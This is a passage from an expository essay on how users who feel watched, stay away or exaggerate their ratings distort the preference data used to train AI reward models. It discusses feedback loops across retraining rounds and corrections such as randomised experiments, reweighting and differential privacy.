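The penalty of 0.14 corresponds to the odds ratio of 0.87 for searching in the Swiss experiment on surveillance news, because −ln(0.87) is 0.14. It would lower the share of people choosing the franker answer from 50% to about 47%, and would reverse a majority who privately prefer that answer only if the majority were smaller than about 53.5%. These figures only illustrate scale, because the experiment measured whether people were comfortable searching, not which of two answers they preferred, and someone uneasy about a search might still pick the same answer. The full penalty could also be larger, because the experiment measured the effect of one more article on people who already felt watched.

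Sometimes caution does no damage at all. If the man is embarrassed by the whole subject, and equally so whichever answer he picks, the penalty cancels:

(*r*(A) − δ) − (*r*(B) − δ) = *r*(A) − *r*(B)

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) point out in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* that adding the same amount to both answers' scores leaves the predicted choice unchanged, as happens when the amount depends only on the question. This is a reason to prefer comparisons to thumbs-up ratings on sensitive subjects. General unease about the subject could make a good answer look bad when it is rated alone, but would cancel out in a comparison.

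### Why more data won't reveal the penalty

A developer who finds that 59% of users choose the franker answer can't tell how many would choose it in private. The private figure could be 59% with no penalty, 70% with a penalty of 0.5, or 79% with a penalty of 1. More comparisons would make the 59% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't separate the preference from the penalty if everyone chose under the same level of observation.

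Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, prove a similar result about people who misperceive how well things turn out. In their model, a user repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results, but misreads them at a fixed rate. If an option succeeds 80% of the time and the user notices only three-quarters of the successes, he behaves exactly like someone who perceives accurately and whose option succeeds 60% of the time. An observer who sees only the choices cannot tell the two people apart, however long he watches.

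Biechy and colleagues also show that an observer can detect confirmation bias by intervening. People with this bias discount results that contradict their expectations, so if the observer makes an option they trust fail repeatedly, they will stick with it longer than an unbiased person would. This test can fail when the misperception doesn't depend on what the person believes. A similar test for an observation penalty would change how closely people feel observed and check whether their choices change.

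Inferring preferences from behaviour is difficult even when people are not being observed. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann that nobody can learn both a person's preferences and how rational that person is from behaviour alone without making normative assumptions. Any method of learning preferences from behaviour must therefore assume something about how guarded people are, and training on choices at face value amounts to assuming that δ is zero.

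The basic model also treats everyone alike, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out, but the penalty probably differs from person to person. If half of users feel no penalty and the other half feel a penalty of 1, about 58% will choose the franker answer, almost the same as if everyone felt a penalty of 0.5. But in the first case half the data are accurate, and a developer who knew which half could recover the true preference from it.

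Developers are unlikely to notice the problem in routine tests, because they usually test a reward model on comparisons collected in the same way as its training data, so both sets contain the same penalty. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiments show how such a test can understate a problem. They trained reward models on data in which two qualities of an answer, truthfulness and following instructions, were either unrelated or strongly correlated. On new examples like the training data, accuracy was 69.3% without the correlation and 67.6% with it. On examples where the two qualities tended to conflict, accuracy was 64.5% without the correlation and 57.8% with it.

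*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) reports that annotators did not notice when researchers swapped their stated preferences, and that reward models learned the resulting errors with no visible change in standard test results. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that working conditions could shift what paid raters reward in a consistent direction, but presents this as a hypothesis to test.

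### Questions that nobody asks

An observation penalty changes the choices people record, but some people will avoid the conversation altogether. Suppose 100 of 1,000 conversations are about sensitive subjects, and people prefer frank advice in 80% of those and 40% of the others. Then suppose people avoid half the sensitive conversations and favour frankness in only 60% of the remaining sensitive ones.

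| Conversations | With nothing withheld | With half the sensitive ones withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 80 of 100 favour frankness (80%) | 30 of 50 (60%) |
| Other | 360 of 900 (40%) | 360 of 900 (40%) |
| All | 440 of 1,000 (44%) | 390 of 950 (41%) |

A company that watched only the overall figure would see a drop of three percentage points and might ignore it, even though the figure for sensitive subjects, where bad advice could do the most harm, had fallen by 20 points.

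This is a severe case because, if nobody changed their choices, all 50 missing conversations must have favoured frankness, since 80 did originally and 30 still do. A less extreme explanation is that some people stayed away and some of those who remained softened their choices. If a random half of the sensitive conversations had disappeared, the share favouring frankness would have stayed at 80% among sensitive conversations and fallen to 42% overall. The distortion therefore depends more on which people leave than on how many.

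A reward model that distinguishes sensitive subjects from others would still score frank answers higher on them, but by a smaller margin. Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while staying close to its original behaviour, as Jiang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment*. Under that method, a weaker preference changes the model's behaviour less. If the two aims have equal weight and the model initially gives frank answers half the time, training on the full data would raise this to 80% on sensitive subjects, but training on the guarded data would raise it only to 60%.

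A reward model that can't identify sensitive subjects has a worse problem, even when users withhold nothing. It learns only the overall preference for frank answers, 44% or 41%, and because both figures are below half, it favours gentle answers on every subject. Guarded users make this harder to fix because they withhold the examples that would teach the model when users want frank answers.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested how well reward models predict people's judgements when people judge only the kinds of question they tend to write. They used a set of comparisons in which some people judged answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, and added artificial labels for how each group would have judged the other's questions. When each group saw only its own kind of question, all three reward models were less than 55% accurate at predicting its judgements of the other kind, compared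 with 50% for guessing. Accuracy improved as the researchers mixed the questions. Similarly, if people who want frank medical advice never ask an assistant about their health, a developer can't safely infer that preference from their questions about recipes.

### Users who exaggerate

Users who deliberately teach an algorithm can skew the data in the opposite direction. According to *User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023), people usually react to the algorithm as well as to what it shows them, though developers often assume they react only to what they are shown.

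A user who wants blunt advice might upvote every blunt answer, even the poor ones, to teach the assistant. In the Bradley–Terry model, this adds a bonus to answer A instead of a penalty, and a bonus of 0.5 would raise the rate at which A is preferred from the true 70% to 79%. If half of users do this and the other half's ratings carry a penalty of 0.5 for A, the average will be 69%. That is close to the true rate, but an assistant that personalised its answers would be too blunt with the first half and too gentle with the second.

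In *Recommending to Strategic Users*, Haupt, Hadfield-Menell and Podimata (2023) analyse how such behaviour affects a whole group. They model a video service that shows each new user a mix of videos, treats what he watches as his true preferences, and then recommends one type. The user knows how the service works and cares about both his current enjoyment and later recommendations.

In their main example, a majority and a minority each have their own type of video, and both also like mainstream ones. A minority viewer might enjoy 90% of mainstream videos and 90% of those aimed at his group. If he cares twice as much about the future as the present, his best plan is to watch no mainstream videos, because the service might otherwise mistake him for a member of the majority. Majority viewers have no reason to change what they watch. The service therefore learns the majority's preferences accurately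 but wrongly infers that the minority dislikes mainstream videos.

Haupt and colleagues prove that, when there are two groups, members of the group that distorts its viewing would do at least as well if the whole group watched naturally. Each person exaggerates to stand out, but together they train the service to treat exaggeration as normal. Similarly, patients using an assistant might downvote every gentle answer to make sure they get medical detail. A new patient with the same illness might then get only detail when he also wanted some comfort.

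This model assumes that users understand exactly how the service learns, which few people do. The researchers also surveyed 100 American TikTok users, and about 60% said they did things to influence their feed, which suggests that people do try to shape what a service learns about them. One reported interacting with videos of the right type "even if I don't really love the content". When asked about a private mode that recorded nothing, 28 said they would watch different things. Ten would watch videos they currently avoided, for instance out of embarrassment, while 18 wanted to explore or to watch things without cluttering their feed. In this small sample, more people held back to manage the algorithm than to protect their image, although they were only predicting what they would do.

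Haupt and colleagues suggest that a service could promise not to learn from certain types of video. Minority viewers could then watch mainstream videos without risk, but the service would have less information about them and its later recommendations might be worse. The same trade-off would apply to an assistant that promised not to learn from health questions, and the promise would work only if users believed it.

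Honest behaviour doesn't guarantee a good result either. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) analyses a recommender that ignores patterns too small to affect its overall accuracy much. When everyone rates honestly, majority users get their favourites and minority users get popular items they dislike. If majority users agree to exaggerate their ratings of what the minority likes, they can improve the minority's recommendations without spoiling their own. Such coordination would be much harder for users of a private assistant, who can't see one another's ratings.

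### When guarded data make people more guarded

The penalty may change from one version of a model to the next. A model trained on vague questions and a recorded preference for general answers might respond stiffly to a frank question. The user might conclude that frankness is unwelcome, so the next round of training data would contain even fewer frank questions. Researchers call this performativity, meaning that using a model changes the data developers use to train its successor.

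A simple equation shows when such a loop grows:

δ(next round) = *a* + *b* · δ(this round)

Here *a* is the caution people would feel whatever the model did, and *b* is how much of one round's caution the retrained model passes on to the next. The table assumes a starting penalty of 0.2, *a* = 0.2, and a true preference for frankness of 70%.

| Training round | Penalty if *b* = 0.5 | Recorded preference | Penalty if *b* = 1.2 | Recorded preference |
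|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 66% | 0.20 | 66% |
| 2 | 0.30 | 63% | 0.44 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.35 | 62% | 0.73 | 53% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 62% | 1.07 | 44% |
| Eventually | 0.40 | 61% | Keeps growing | Keeps falling |

When *b* is between 0 and 1, the penalty settles at *a* / (1 − *b*), which is twice its starting value in this example. If the cause of the caution disappears, so that *a* is zero, the penalty halves each round and shrinks towards zero. When *b* is above 1, even a brief scare starts a penalty that keeps growing, although in practice it would stop growing once people were hiding everything they could or had given up on the assistant.

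Nobody appears to have measured *b* for an assistant, and it could be negative. People who ask frankly may get better answers and become more open. Memory may also build rapport, as the exploratory disclosure results in the Google DeepMind trial suggest. If *b* is negative, the loop would undo some of the initial caution.

Mathematicians have studied a more general version of this problem. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) summarises the standard result, which Perdomo and colleagues proved in 2020. If several assumptions hold and a number called ρ is below 1, repeated retraining settles on a single stable model. If any one of the assumptions fails, retraining can fail to settle. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) explains that, in practice, the data mustn't change too much when the model changes, relative to how sharply the training objective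 separates the best model from slightly worse ones.

Chat models may not meet this condition. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) points out that a small change in a reward model can cause a large change in the model trained on it, and therefore in the answers people judge next. In that case, the theorem can't be used to rule out a spiral, though assistants aren't necessarily in one.

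A stable model can also be wrong. In the left half of the table, retraining eventually stops changing anything, but the recorded preference is 61% instead of 70%. *Statistical Inference under Performativity* (2026) notes that reaching a stable point doesn't show how uncertain the result is. To measure that uncertainty, researchers must estimate from data how strongly people respond to a new model (*b* in the simple equation).

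Missing data weaken the guarantee further. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study systems that learn outcomes only for the people they accept, as when a bank never finds out whether rejected applicants would have repaid a loan. They show that retraining only on the observed cases can distort the process and undermine its convergence. Their modified training objective keeps the result within a limited distance of the true stable point. With an assistant, users reject the system, so the method would need a new model of who leaves and why.

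A user can get stuck in a worse habit even if the company never retrains anything. Biechy and colleagues prove that someone who discounts disappointing results has some chance of choosing a worse option forever. For example, a user who is convinced that vague questions work well enough may never find out how well frank ones work.

### Correcting the data

The most reliable way to measure the penalty is to vary it at random. A company could show the same pairs of answers to two random groups, one with memory on and one with it off, or one whose chats it keeps for years and one whose chats it deletes within days. The difference in penalty is then the difference in log-odds:

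δ(on) − δ(off) = ln(odds with memory off) − ln(odds with memory on)

If 68% of people choose the franker answer with memory off and 59% do so with memory on, memory lowers the log-odds of choosing it by about 0.4. But people with memory off may still feel a little watched. If that lowers their log-odds by 0.1, the true preference is 70% and the full reduction with memory on is 0.5. The experiment therefore measures only the caution that memory adds. It also depends on people knowing and believing their memory setting, and on guarded people not dropping out. The music-player experiment by Cen and colleagues used this approach by changing only what listeners believed about the algorithm. No one appears to have published a version that corrects a language model's reward data.

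Kobalczyk and van der Schaar regard randomly assigning questions and answers to a representative group of people as the gold standard. This would also help with missing conversations, because a company could pay people to compare answers to sensitive questions they would never have asked its assistant. But this approach assumes that a healthy person judges an answer about breathlessness much as someone frightened by the symptom would.

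Reweighting takes fewer resources. If half the sensitive conversations are missing, a developer can count each remaining one twice. In the example of 1,000 conversations, this raises the overall preference for frankness only from 41% to 42%, and the preference in sensitive conversations stays at 60%. The method would recover the original 44% if the missing conversations resembled those that remained. But when people's preferences affect whether they leave, the correct weights depend on the preferences the developer is trying to learn.

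Researchers have tested reweighting on language-model reward models, though not with users who felt observed. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) simulated users who copy an answer only if they both like it and are inclined to act. The researchers hid some of the positive feedback in three existing datasets and checked how well each method recovered the true ratings. The table gives R², where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means no better than always predicting the average.

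| Method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.118 | 0.146 | 0.554 |
| Standard reweighting | 0.055 | 0.148 | 0.591 |
| ImplicitRM, the researchers' method | 0.311 | 0.521 | 0.787 |

Standard reweighting made predictions worse on one dataset and barely helped on another, partly because it treated every uncopied answer as disliked. ImplicitRM separately estimates whether a user liked an answer and whether they were likely to respond to it. It did much better, but Wang and colleagues prove that it is unbiased only if those estimates are correct. It also assumes that anyone who copies an answer really likes it, which rules out people copying answers to teach the assistant. Most importantly, it needs a record of every answer, including those that got no response, and questions that people never asked leave no such record.

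Developers could instead include δ in the reward model and let it vary with the subject and the type of account. They might set it to zero for recipes and estimate it for health questions by comparing work accounts with personal ones. This works only if each person wants the same answers on both accounts. Someone who picks a formal answer at work may really prefer it there, and developers would then wrongly attribute his choice to fear.

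In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, reward models designed to separate a user's goal from the type of question handled mismatched examples better. This is somewhat encouraging, but the researchers gave the models each user's goal, and no company can observe how guarded a user feels. The researchers suggest asking people to explain their choices. That could help with differences in goals, but it is less promising here because a guarded person may also give a guarded explanation.

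### Adding noise to protect people's choices

Another approach is to give people less reason to be guarded. In randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for surveys on sensitive subjects, a person's device sometimes reverses his choice before sending it. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) gives the probability that the true choice survives:

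α = e^ε / (e^ε + 1)

A smaller ε means more privacy. When ε is 1, the device sends the true choice 73% of the time and the opposite 27% of the time, so nobody who sees a single choice can be sure it is the true one.

The noise makes a true preference of 70% look like 59%, just as an observation penalty of 0.5 does. The difference is that the developer knows how often the devices reverse choices, and can calculate the true share *p* from the recorded share *q*:

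*p* = (*q* + α − 1) / (2α − 1)

*A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment* (2025) builds the same kind of correction into model training. The correction makes estimates less precise, and in this example the developer would need about five times as many comparisons to estimate the preference equally well. The formula also recovers only what people told their devices, so if they still feel watched and choose the gentler answer, it will recover that guarded choice.

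Randomised response is one way to achieve differential privacy, a guarantee that changing one record alters the probability of any result by at most a set factor. When ε is 1, that factor is about 2.7. The protection weakens with repetition, so a user who expresses the same opinion in a hundred ratings reveals far more than one who expresses it once.

The privacy guarantee from Jiang and colleagues covers only which answer a person preferred. They assume that the question and both answers are not secret. That is reasonable when a paid rater compares summaries of a public Reddit post, but the guarantee would do little for the breathless man, whose question is the sensitive part. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) aims to protect the question, the answers and the choice.

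Tests on language models show that training can still work with this kind of protection. Jiang and colleagues found that simply reversing some choices biases direct preference optimisation, a common training method that learns from comparisons without a separate reward model. Their alternative randomly changes how much each comparison counts, so that the training signal is correct on average. They report training models with 3 billion to 32 billion parameters without a notable loss of quality. *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data* (2026) applies three privacy methods to answers from the World Values Survey, an international study of people's beliefs. Two of them, including randomised response, randomise the answers before training, while the third adds noise during training.

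These tests add noise to choices that people had already made, so they can't show whether protection makes anyone more candid. There is reason to doubt that it does, because the written assurance of encryption in Kazakhstan had no detectable effect on how many people declined to answer. A company could test this by offering randomised response to a random half of its users, explaining it to them, and comparing the corrected preferences of the two groups. If protection makes people more candid, the protected group should favour frank answers more often than the other group on sensitive subjects and about as often on everything else.
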